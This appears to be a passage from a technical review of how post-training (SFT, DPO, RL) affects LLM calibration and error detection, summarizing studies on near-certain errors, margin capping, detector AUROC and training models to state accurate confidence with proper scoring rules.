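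The advantage of a separate confidence score depends on how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and on whether people use it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only wrong answers, attach 0% confidence to each, and have a calibration error of zero. People who ignored the scores would be worse off than with a model that declined to answer. A company that deploys the model can protect them by hiding every answer whose confidence is below a threshold, and it can later change the threshold without retraining the model.

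## What training does to the signals that error detectors use

A company that hides answers below a confidence threshold needs a given confidence score to correspond to the same chance of being correct after the model is trained further. Early evidence suggested that further training changes this relationship. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, and less well calibrated afterward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that instruction tuning and RL from human feedback generally harm calibration, even when accuracy improves, because developers optimize what they measure and rarely measure calibration.

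Poor calibration alone wouldn't stop anyone from finding errors, as model C in the first section's example shows. Two experiments from 2026 studied error detection more directly. One found that training makes errors much harder to detect, and the other found that it makes them easier.

### Errors made with near certainty

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 short factual questions. About 9,800 came from TriviaQA and the rest from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. They measured confidence in an answer, $\bar{p}$, as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is the average log-probability described earlier converted back to a scale from 0 to 1. They then counted near-certain errors, which are wrong answers with $\bar{p}$ of at least 0.95. The last two columns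 below are calculated from their published counts.

| Model | Near-certain errors: base | Instruction-tuned | Increase | Wrong share of near-certain answers: base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14× | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35× | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16× | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10× | 3.2% | 10.5% |
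| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20× | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Part of the increase comes from higher overall confidence, as the instruction-tuned models gave two to four times as many near-certain answers, most of them correct. But the share of near-certain answers that were wrong also rose, from about 3% to between 10% and 26%. This share matters more to someone who accepts every answer above 95%, because that threshold now offers much less protection. Still, only 5% to 16% of the instruction-tuned models' errors were near-certain.

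The grading could have exaggerated the problem by marking some correct answers wrong. A program checked each answer for a listed name of the right entity, and chat models phrase their answers more freely. Two annotators therefore reviewed 500 near-certain answers that the program had marked wrong and confirmed that 493 were wrong. This is good evidence for the counts in the table, but nobody reviewed the lower-confidence answers, which also affect accuracy and ECE.

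The paper's accuracy figures contradict each other. In the main results, the instruction-tuned models are 8 to 11 points less accurate than the base models, but in a breakdown by question set, four of the five instruction-tuned models are 9 to 15 points more accurate. ECE rises several-fold in both sets of results, so calibration probably got worse, but the exact figures are unreliable.

The paper also reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones, barely better than guessing. It has no table for these figures and doesn't specify which answers they cover. The closest table covers 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model, all near-certain. On these answers, self-consistency, which also relies on repeated sampling, had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B.

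If the 0.51 comes from a similar selection, it should be low, because models tend to repeat near-certain answers and resampling misses repeated errors. The base models made too few near-certain errors for a similar test of 500, so their 0.78 may cover answers at all confidence levels. In that case, the drop from 0.78 to 0.51 is between scores on two different tasks. The self-consistency results also contain a mistake, because the same row of the table reports that the detector for Qwen3-8B can catch 95% of errors with no false alarms, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.95.

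The results do support the narrower claim that near-certain errors are hard to find by resampling. Across ten new samples, Mistral-7B repeated 68% of its near-certain errors and Qwen3-8B repeated 72%. These errors resemble the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. Other signals worked somewhat better on near-certain answers. The entropy of the model's final prediction had an AUROC of 0.686 on Mistral-7B and 0.732 on Qwen3-8B. Probes on Mistral-7B's late layers reached about 0.80, both before and after ten epochs of DPO.

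### The chat format, the training stages and growing margins

Instruction-tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, fixed markup that separates the user's words from the model's. The template itself might raise confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier calibration studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user, which gives some reason to suspect the template.

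Huang and colleagues tested three model families with and without the template. The last column, again calculated from their counts, is the share of the increase over the base model that disappeared when they removed the template.

| Model | Near-certain errors: base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template | Share of increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
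| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

In two of the three families, most of the increase disappeared when the template was removed, although they conclude that the changed weights account for most of it. The weights clearly matter too, since even without the template the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models. However, the control is flawed because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples, while the prompt without a template contained only the question. The counts also seem sensitive to the setup, because Qwen3-8B made 924 near-certain errors with its template in this test and 1,768 in the main comparison.

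The researchers tested Tülu 3 to see at which training stage the errors appear. Tülu 3 is a series of open models built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, and its developers published a checkpoint after each stage. In the last stage, RL with verifiable rewards, the model gets a reward when a program confirms that its answer is right.

| Stage | Near-certain errors | Wrong share of near-certain answers | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
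|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so longer answers can't explain the trend. SFT alone quadrupled the near-certain errors, which means preference training and RL are not the only causes. But the stages used different training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of each objective.

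In a second series, based on Mistral-7B, SFT appeared to cut near-certain errors from 186 to 13. But the SFT model answered in full sentences, and their ordinary words lowered the average token probability because they could easily have been different. With the threshold at 0.80 instead of 0.95, the SFT model made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). A fixed threshold on average token probability can give misleading comparisons between models that phrase their answers differently.

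Huang and colleagues' explanation centers on the margin in the table. Before choosing a token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities. The margin $M$ is the gap between the two highest logits. If only two tokens are plausible, the top one has probability $1/(1+e^{-M})$, which is 73% for a margin of 1 and 98% for a margin of 4.

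DPO puts no limit on this kind of growth. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss given earlier. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{DPO}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which is negative for every finite $\Delta$. However far apart the two answers already are, separating them further still lowers the loss slightly. When a pair concerns a fact that the model doesn't know, training can lower the loss by making the model more certain without teaching it the fact. But the slope gets very small as $\Delta$ grows, so the argument gives the direction of the pressure and not how far ordinary training goes. The loss can also fall without the better answer becoming more likely.

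The researchers also read the prediction at each layer of the network. For near-certain answers, the margin stayed close to zero until about the last 15% of the layers, then rose above 4. Correct answers showed the same pattern, so the pattern shows where the certainty arises but doesn't help identify errors.

### Capping the margin

If unlimited growth is the problem, a cap should help. Huang and colleagues changed the loss to

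$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\; M_{max})\bigr)\right], \qquad M_{max} = M_0\, e^{-\gamma H / \ln |V|}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the starting model's first-token prediction and $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary. Once $\beta\Delta$ reaches the cap, the pair stops affecting the weights. With their settings of $M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, the cap is 3.8 where the starting model is certain and 1.4 where it considers all tokens equally likely.

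Mistral-7B-Instruct made 1,615 near-certain errors before it was trained on 3,000 preference pairs. After one pass through the pairs, it made 1,630 with standard DPO and 1,591 with the cap. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with standard DPO and 1,559 with the cap, or 35.3% fewer, and accuracy was 43.8% with standard DPO and 47.6% with the cap. The cap therefore has a large benefit only after heavy overtraining. It kept the number of near-certain errors from rising, but the model still made more than 15 times as many as its base version.

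Other results partly support the explanation. A smaller $\beta$, which allows more drift from the starting model, gave larger margins and more near-certain errors (1,701 at 0.05 versus 1,595 at 0.20). But on Qwen3-8B, DPO produced no runaway margin and the cap made no real difference, although this model had the largest increase in the original comparison. The adjustment for entropy may not matter much. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, standard DPO gave 153 near-certain errors, compared with 142 for a fixed cap and 138 for the entropy-based cap.

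The cap also affected error detection. The AUROC of $\bar{p}$ among near-certain answers was 0.612 before the extra training, 0.564 after standard DPO and 0.714 after capped DPO. The entropy of the final prediction followed the same pattern (0.686, 0.615 and 0.781). This is the paper's most direct evidence that the choice of training objective can help or harm a detector. The improvement over the starting model is puzzling, though, because a limit on change should at best preserve the existing signal.

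### Better detection after training on the task

In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models that were already instruction-tuned (LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B). They trained each model on 2,500 questions from one dataset and tested it on about 2,000 others from the same dataset. The datasets were TriviaQA, NQ-Open (a set of real search queries) and SQuAD. The first two require the model to answer from memory, whereas SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer. They used ordinary SFT on short reference answers, and either updated all the weights or used LoRA or one of two variants of it, DoRA and PiSSA.

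With the three adapter methods, accuracy rose by at most 6.1 points on TriviaQA, 3.1 on NQ-Open and 1.6 on SQuAD. Many detectors improved by more than that. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points (hundredths), averaged over the three methods.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
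| LLaMA, NQ-Open | +5 | +2 | +7 | 0 | +5 |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | +5 | +2 | +6 | −2 | +3 |
| LLaMA, SQuAD | +6 | +6 | +1 | +5 | −5 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | +1 | +4 | +7 | −4 | +1 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | +4 | +2 | +8 | −2 | +1 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | +10 | +14 | +8 | +9 | 0 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | +6 | +6 | +11 | +3 | +5 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | +10 | +10 | +11 | +4 | +5 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | +7 | +11 | +3 | +7 | −2 |

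The first two detectors compare ten sampled answers. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. These three detectors improved in every row. Results were mixed for mean token entropy, which averages how spread out the model's prediction is at each token, and for predictive entropy, which is based on the log-probability of the whole response. Fine-tuning all the weights gave a similar pattern, with gains of up to 16 points for SelfCheckGPT.

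GPT-5-mini graded each answer against the reference answers, which is more flexible than string matching, and it agreed with human raters on 99 of 100 sampled answers. But the researchers excluded refusals from the evaluation. LLaMA refused 106 of 1,805 NQ-Open questions before training and at most 3 after training with any of the adapter methods. Refusals can be useful warnings, so the AUROC figures leave out one way fine-tuning may have made errors harder to spot.

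Fine-tuning made the models' answers a clearer guide to correctness, but it did not consistently do the same for their hidden states. The researchers trained new probes for each version of each model and kept the best layer. After training with the adapter methods, the probes did better in all nine TriviaQA comparisons, though by almost nothing on Mistral, and worse in all nine on NQ-Open, where Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.775 to about 0.73. On SQuAD, whether they improved or worsened depended on the model.

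### Less varied answers

Hu and colleagues link the improvement to more uniform answers. If a model sometimes replies with a name and sometimes with a sentence, part of the difference between its samples is only wording, which a detector may treat as uncertainty about the fact. Fine-tuning on short answers removes much of this variation, so the remaining disagreement is more likely to be about the fact.

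Varied answer length is a problem for sequence probability too. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 3-token answer scores 0.73 and a 15-token answer scores 0.21, even if both are correct. Perplexity adjusts for length, so making answers more uniform in length should improve it less. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, its AUROC rose less than that of sequence probability for all three models. This fits the explanation, but the study was not designed to test it.

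The researchers did test whether a prompt could have the same effect as training. They gave LLaMA-3.2-3B ten examples of short answers (five for SQuAD) and left its weights unchanged:

| Questions | Version | Mean length in tokens | Standard deviation of length | Semantic entropy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Original | 11.9 | 5.0 | 0.701 |
| NQ-Open | Examples in prompt | 10.9 | 9.0 | 0.675 |
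| NQ-Open | LoRA | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.741 |
| TriviaQA | Original | 7.1 | 4.3 | 0.815 |
| TriviaQA | Examples in prompt | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.807 |
| TriviaQA | LoRA | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.853 |
| SQuAD | Original | 9.3 | 4.7 | 0.715 |
| SQuAD | Examples in prompt | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.767 |
| SQuAD | LoRA | 6.0 | 2.9 | 0.805 |

On NQ-Open and TriviaQA, the examples did not make answer lengths more uniform, and detection did not improve. On SQuAD, the examples made lengths more uniform, and the AUROC rose by 5 points without any training, close to the average gain from the three adapter methods. This suggests that uniform answers improve detection whether or not they come from training. Hu and colleagues conclude that only training makes answers uniform when the model has to answer from memory, but they tried only one set of examples per dataset, on one model. A prompt with stricter format requirements might also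 work.

The measure of variation is also indirect, because it tracks how much answer length varies across different questions, whereas semantic entropy depends on differences among answers to the same question. The link between uniform answers and better detection is therefore plausible, but so far mainly a correlation.

### Why the two results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which answers each group scored. Both experiments include Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Hu and colleagues scored its TriviaQA answers at all confidence levels and found an AUROC of 0.787 for semantic entropy before any further training. Huang and colleagues report 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. Yaldiz and colleagues report 0.813 for GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, so semantic entropy can work well after instruction tuning. It seems to fail on near-certain answers in particular.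 No single test has confirmed this, and Hu's and Huang's groups also sampled answers at different levels of randomness.

The two findings can both be true of the same model, because AUROC depends only on ranking. Hu and colleagues did not measure calibration, but they found that fewer errors fell in the more confident half of a model's answers after fine-tuning, with the share dropping from 34.7% by up to 5 points for LLaMA on NQ-Open. They split the answers at each model's own median confidence, so this doesn't show whether confidence rose overall. Their fine-tuned models could rank errors better and still make more errors above 95% confidence. Someone who fine-tunes a model should therefore check the threshold as well as the AUROC.

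Two experiments suggest that answer format is part of the explanation, though both used imperfect controls. Removing the chat template eliminated between 50% and 85% of the increase in near-certain errors, and adding examples to the prompt improved detection on SQuAD.

The different starting points may matter too, though this is conjecture. The base models in the first experiment saw examples of short answers, while the instruction-tuned models answered in a conversational setting. The second experiment began with conversational models and trained them to give short answers again, so it may have undone some of the damage found in the first. Testing this would require following one model from its base version through instruction tuning and then task fine-tuning, with the same questions and detectors throughout.

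The training objective also differed. Hu and colleagues used only SFT, while post-training usually adds preference training or RL. Neither experiment varied the objective while keeping the questions, the data and all the detectors the same. But there is a theoretical reason to expect the objective to matter, and other studies have tested whether it does.

### Calibration under SFT, RL and DPO

The theory concerns what each objective rewards. *Know When You're Wrong* starts from the standard SFT loss, the average negative log-probability of the training answers:

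$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\right] = D_{KL}(P_{data}\,\|\,\pi) + \text{const}$$

The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data, and it is zero only when they match. Suppose a model can't tell apart the questions in some group, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%. If the model gives A probability $p$, its average loss is $-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at the calibrated probability, $p = 0.6$.

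In ordinary RL, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$. This is highest at $p = 1$, so the ideal model always answers A with full confidence and is right 60% of the time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model softens this effect. If the starting model gives A 60%, the RL objective described earlier is highest when

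$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\,e^{0.2/\beta}$$

This gives a probability of 65% for $\beta = 1$ and 92% for $\beta = 0.1$. With the weaker penalties common in practice, the probability approaches 100%. A reward that also depends on the model's stated confidence can change this incentive, as described in a later section.

DPO is a less obvious case because its loss does encourage accurate probabilities, but only about which of two answers is better. It doesn't encourage the model to give an answer a probability that matches how often such answers are right.

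*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes a similar prediction and tests it on three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The study measured calibration over the meanings of answers, which semantic entropy also uses. It found good calibration even in base models with a billion parameters or fewer.

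This theory applies more to calibration than to AUROC. Training could push every probability towards 0 or 1 but preserve their order, and so leave AUROC unchanged. Something close to this happened with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose last training stage was RL. *Know When You're Wrong* sorted the model's TriviaQA answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the top six groups, the average confidence rounded to 100%, but accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. The AUROC was still 0.829, because tiny differences in confidence helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

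### Repairing calibration with another round of SFT

The researchers behind *Know When You're Wrong* then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further with SFT, DPO or GRPO, a common RL method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. All three versions used the same underlying data from seven tasks. For the four multiple-choice and classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For maths and trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", much as in P(True). The averages over the seven tasks were:

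| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT improved both calibration and the ranking of answers, so it is a promising way to correct overconfidence left by RL. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the table shows a smaller change. ECE fell under both, and AUROC fell only under DPO. The researchers attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence is already near 100%. In this experiment, GRPO and DPO mostly failed to correct the existing overconfidence, with less evidence that they made it worse. The model had already been through RL, which may have left little room for further harm.

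Another weakness of the comparison with DPO is that, for maths and trivia questions, the worse answer in each pair was an empty string. These pairs therefore taught the model nothing about the difference between right and wrong answers. The training data also included separate examples of judging an answer, but the AUROC on maths problems still fell from 0.773 to 0.629. DPO with realistic wrong answers might do better.

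Those judging examples also complicate the SFT result, because they paired the model's correct and incorrect answers with the right verdicts. For maths and trivia, SFT therefore trained the confidence signal directly. The four classification tasks are a cleaner test because their confidence comes from the answer itself. ECE fell there too, from 0.132–0.196 to 0.013–0.040, as the theory predicts. However, all the tests used the same tasks as the training, and only one model went through the repair.

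The repair also depended on whose answers the model learned from. Accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when the model was trained on the solutions supplied with the dataset, but rose to 94.6% when it was trained on its own correct solutions. The repair lowered accuracy on trivia questions without supporting documents from 54.2% to 52.5%.

To test whether better calibration is useful in practice, the researchers let the model look up documents only when its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Before the repair, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a confidence between those values. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. The main benefit was that an operator could control how often the model looked up documents by adjusting the threshold.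 At a threshold of 0.7, the repaired model did so for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have had from doing so for all of them. Its advantage over the original model was smaller when the two did roughly equal numbers of lookups. The repaired model gained 8.3 points from lookups on 19% of questions, and the original gained 7.9 points from lookups on 22%.

### When SFT harms calibration

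The theory gives no guarantee for questions unlike the training data, and SFT can harm a model's performance on them. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. Standard SFT raised its accuracy on questions about them from 53.5% to 83.5%. On TruthfulQA, which is unrelated to those authors, its accuracy fell by 13.9 points and the Brier score of its stated confidence got worse by 14.7 points. Since a Brier score also reflects accuracy, part of this change may come from the additional wrong answers. Stated confidence is also a different signal from the token probabilities that the theory describes.

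Their remedy makes the learning rate, which controls how much each training step alters the weights, inversely proportional to the square root of the current loss. The model therefore changes less when the material is unfamiliar. It kept nearly all of the new knowledge, with 83.3% accuracy on the invented authors, and the drop on TruthfulQA shrank to 2.6 points. The remedy protected confidence less well, leaving the Brier score 9.1 points worse than before training.

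## Fine-tuning only the confidence a model states

Most of the training described so far aims at better answers and changes confidence as a side effect. Training can also aim at the confidence itself. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two models to state more accurate confidence, and the models were right about as often afterwards as before. Whether to train a model and what to improve are therefore separate choices:

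| Goal | Weights changed | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers | FactTune, FLAME | DoLa, inference-time intervention |
| Better confidence | Steyvers and colleagues | Semantic entropy, P(True) |

Li and colleagues called both kinds of training "orthogonal" to their own method, although training for confidence has the same goal.

### Training on graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) took an earlier step in this direction in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*. They had Llama-2 and Mistral models answer questions from 16 datasets, graded the answers, and used about 20,000 of them to train each model to predict whether its own answers were correct. In one version, they trained only a probe on the frozen model's last layer. In the most successful version, they gave the model a prompt containing the question and answer, asked whether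 the answer was correct, and trained the reply with LoRA. The confidence is the probability of the reply that means "yes", much as in P(True). Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions lowered the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108.

The probe beat untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but training the reply worked better when the models had to write their own answers. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Accuracy can't change under this method, because the model answers with its original weights and uses the trained ones only to judge those answers. Kapoor and colleagues regard switching between the two sets of weights as a drawback and would prefer one model that does both.

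The models partly learned which questions are hard. When the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, only the question could help predict the grade. The resulting confidence was still about as good as the probe's, though much worse than after normal training. Models also didn't seem to gain much from special access to their own knowledge, since Mistral-7B ranked Llama-2-7B's answers better than Llama-2-7B did. In practice, an open model could therefore learn to score a closed model's answers.

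The improvement in ranking answers also carried over to new material more easily than the improvement in calibration. The training data included no programming, yet on 62 easy programming problems AUROC rose for all three models tested. ECE improved for only one model and got slightly worse for the other two.

### Turning agreement into a number

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. They trained GPT-4.1-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they didn't need its weights. They made the training examples as follows:

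1. Sample ten answers to a question and take the most common one as the target answer.
2. Compute the agreement $s$, the share of samples that match it.
3. Replace $s$ with $a(s)$, the observed accuracy on all questions with that level of agreement. On MMLU-PRO, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, agreement of 8 out of 10 might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%.
4. Add a random number between −0.05 and 0.05, and use the result as the target confidence.

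They then used ordinary SFT on sentences containing the target answer and target confidence. The method uses the correct answers only in step 3, which pools them over many questions. The model learns to repeat its own most common answer, so there is little reason to expect its accuracy to rise.

The next table shows the results of training on MMLU-PRO, GSM8K and TriviaQA together. The training data included no examples from the table's last three datasets, which cover common misconceptions, medicine and law.

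| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini: AUROC | ECE | Accuracy | Llama-3.1-70B: AUROC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 | 30% → 33% | 0.51 → 0.71 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 38% → 43% |
| GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 | 21% → 20% | 0.62 → 0.84 | 0.66 → 0.05 | 30% → 26% |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 49% → 48% | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 64% → 67% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 81% → 78% | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 80% → 82% |
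| MetaMedQA | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 69% → 68% | 0.54 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 62% → 62% |
| LegalBench | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 58% → 62% | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 56% → 52% |

Before training, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors on MMLU-PRO and GSM8K, but afterwards it was fairly useful. The starting ECE figures on the first three datasets are worse than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed, and the remaining questions were harder. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right on 46% of all GSM8K questions but only 23% of those in the test set.

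Training also reduced the number of answers needed to estimate confidence. On the same three test sets, agreement among ten samples from the untrained GPT-4.1-mini had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.80 and 0.79. With a single answer, the trained model came close to the first two figures and beat the third. Llama's confidence after training was slightly worse than agreement on all three sets.

The improvement in calibration comes from step 3, which uses the answer key to map the agreement among the model's samples to accuracy. When GPT-4.1-mini was trained without this step to state the raw agreement, its ECE after training on each dataset separately was 0.31 on MMLU-PRO, 0.37 on GSM8K and 0.23 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.05, 0.04 and 0.08 with the mapping. AUROC differed by no more than 0.03 in either direction, which makes sense because the mapping, like post-hoc recalibration, largely keeps the order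 of the agreement scores.

These targets can't teach the model to spot its self-consistent errors, because every question with full agreement gets nearly the same target.

### New subjects and comparisons between questions

AUROC rose on all three new subjects for both models, in most cases by about 5 points. Calibration improved less consistently, with ECE falling on medical and legal questions but roughly doubling on TruthfulQA for both models. One possible reason is that most of the MMLU-PRO and GSM8K training questions had low target confidences, while the models answer about 80% of TruthfulQA questions correctly. Anyone who uses a fixed confidence threshold should recheck it on each new subject.

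Training on a narrow set of questions can also make a model's answers less accurate. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6% after it was trained on trivia alone. This didn't happen when the training data included maths.

Steyvers and colleagues then tested a related task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. If both tasks drew on the same internal estimate, training on one should help with the other. For GPT-4.1-mini on the three new subjects, training on single questions did not improve the model's choices between two questions on average. Training on comparisons did not change the ECE of stated confidence and slightly lowered its AUROC.

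Training on both tasks together improved stated confidence on the new subjects more than training on single questions alone, raising AUROC by about 3 points for each model. But joint training also used more examples, which may account for some of the gain, and it made Llama worse at comparisons than comparison training alone. The researchers conclude that the models learn two separate routines. Someone who needs to compare two questions can instead ask them one at a time and compare the stated numbers.

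### Rewarding accurate confidence

The targets in this method are only estimates of the chance that an answer is right. RL can avoid these estimates because the reward can be based on whether each answer was right, but the wrong reward would encourage overconfidence. Suppose a model has probability $p$ of being right and states confidence $c$. If it earned $c$ for a right answer and lost $c$ for a wrong one, its average reward would be $pc - (1-p)c = (2p-1)c$. Whenever $p$ is above 0.5, the model would maximize its average reward by stating full confidence.

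A proper scoring rule is a reward for stated confidence that is highest on average when $c = p$. The logarithmic rule gives $\log c$ for a right answer and $\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so the average reward is

$$f(c) = p\log c + (1-p)\log(1-c)$$

Its slope is

$$f'(c) = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

which is zero only when $p(1-c) = (1-p)c$, that is, when $c = p$. The second derivative, $-p/c^2 - (1-p)/(1-c)^2$, is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so this point is the maximum. For $p = 0.7$, a stated confidence of 0.7 earns −0.61 on average, 0.9 earns −0.76 and 0.99 earns −1.39. The squared error behind the Brier score gives another proper rule, which the next section covers together with rewards for the answer itself.

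Kapoor and colleagues already used the logarithmic rule in another form. They trained a model to reply "yes" to right answers and "no" to wrong ones. If $c$ is the probability of "yes", this training minimizes $-\log c$ for right answers and essentially $-\log(1-c)$ for wrong ones.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic scoring rule as an RL reward for confidence stated as a whole number from 0 to 10. The model first answers the question. Training then treats that answer as fixed and adjusts the model only for the confidence that follows, so the model can't earn a higher reward by changing its answer. Since $\log 0$ is undefined, 0 is replaced with 0.001 inside the logarithm. Stating 10 instead of 9 then raises the expected reward only if the answer has at least about a 98% chance of being right.

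They trained five models on TriviaQA and tested them on new questions from the same dataset:

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.677 → 0.879 | 66.6% → 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.598 → 0.907 | 41.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.582 → 0.893 | 52.4% → 52.8% |
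| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.562 → 0.865 | 66.9% → 68.3% |

On Llama-3-8B, the trained confidence ranked answers better than agreement among ten samples did, which had an AUROC of 0.821. It also ranked them better than a trained probe did on four of the five models, although the probe was better calibrated on all five. Training confidence on trivia helped somewhat on medical exam questions, where Llama-3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 and its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On commonsense questions, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64 but ECE did not improve.

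The proof shows that the best possible policy is perfectly calibrated, but training may not find it. The two Qwen models still had an ECE of 0.13 or more. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that RL of this kind learns only from confidence values that the model itself produces. If a model nearly always states 9 or 10, RL will seldom reinforce a 3, even when a 3 would get a higher reward. The paper's method, CalibSFT, therefore uses SFT to change the model's usual confidence values before RL. Bani-Harouni and colleagues didn't test whether this would have helped the Qwen models.

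### Why models don't state what their activations contain

Probes can find evidence of errors in a model's activations, but the model needs training to report that evidence, because careful prompting is not enough. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that telling a model to reflect its internal probabilities doesn't by itself make its stated confidence follow them. The tone of a prompt can also raise the stated confidence without making it more informative.

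Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation of miscalibration in the activations of three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe reads the activations along one direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions were nearly perpendicular in every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The researchers call miscalibration a "readout failure", meaning that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence.

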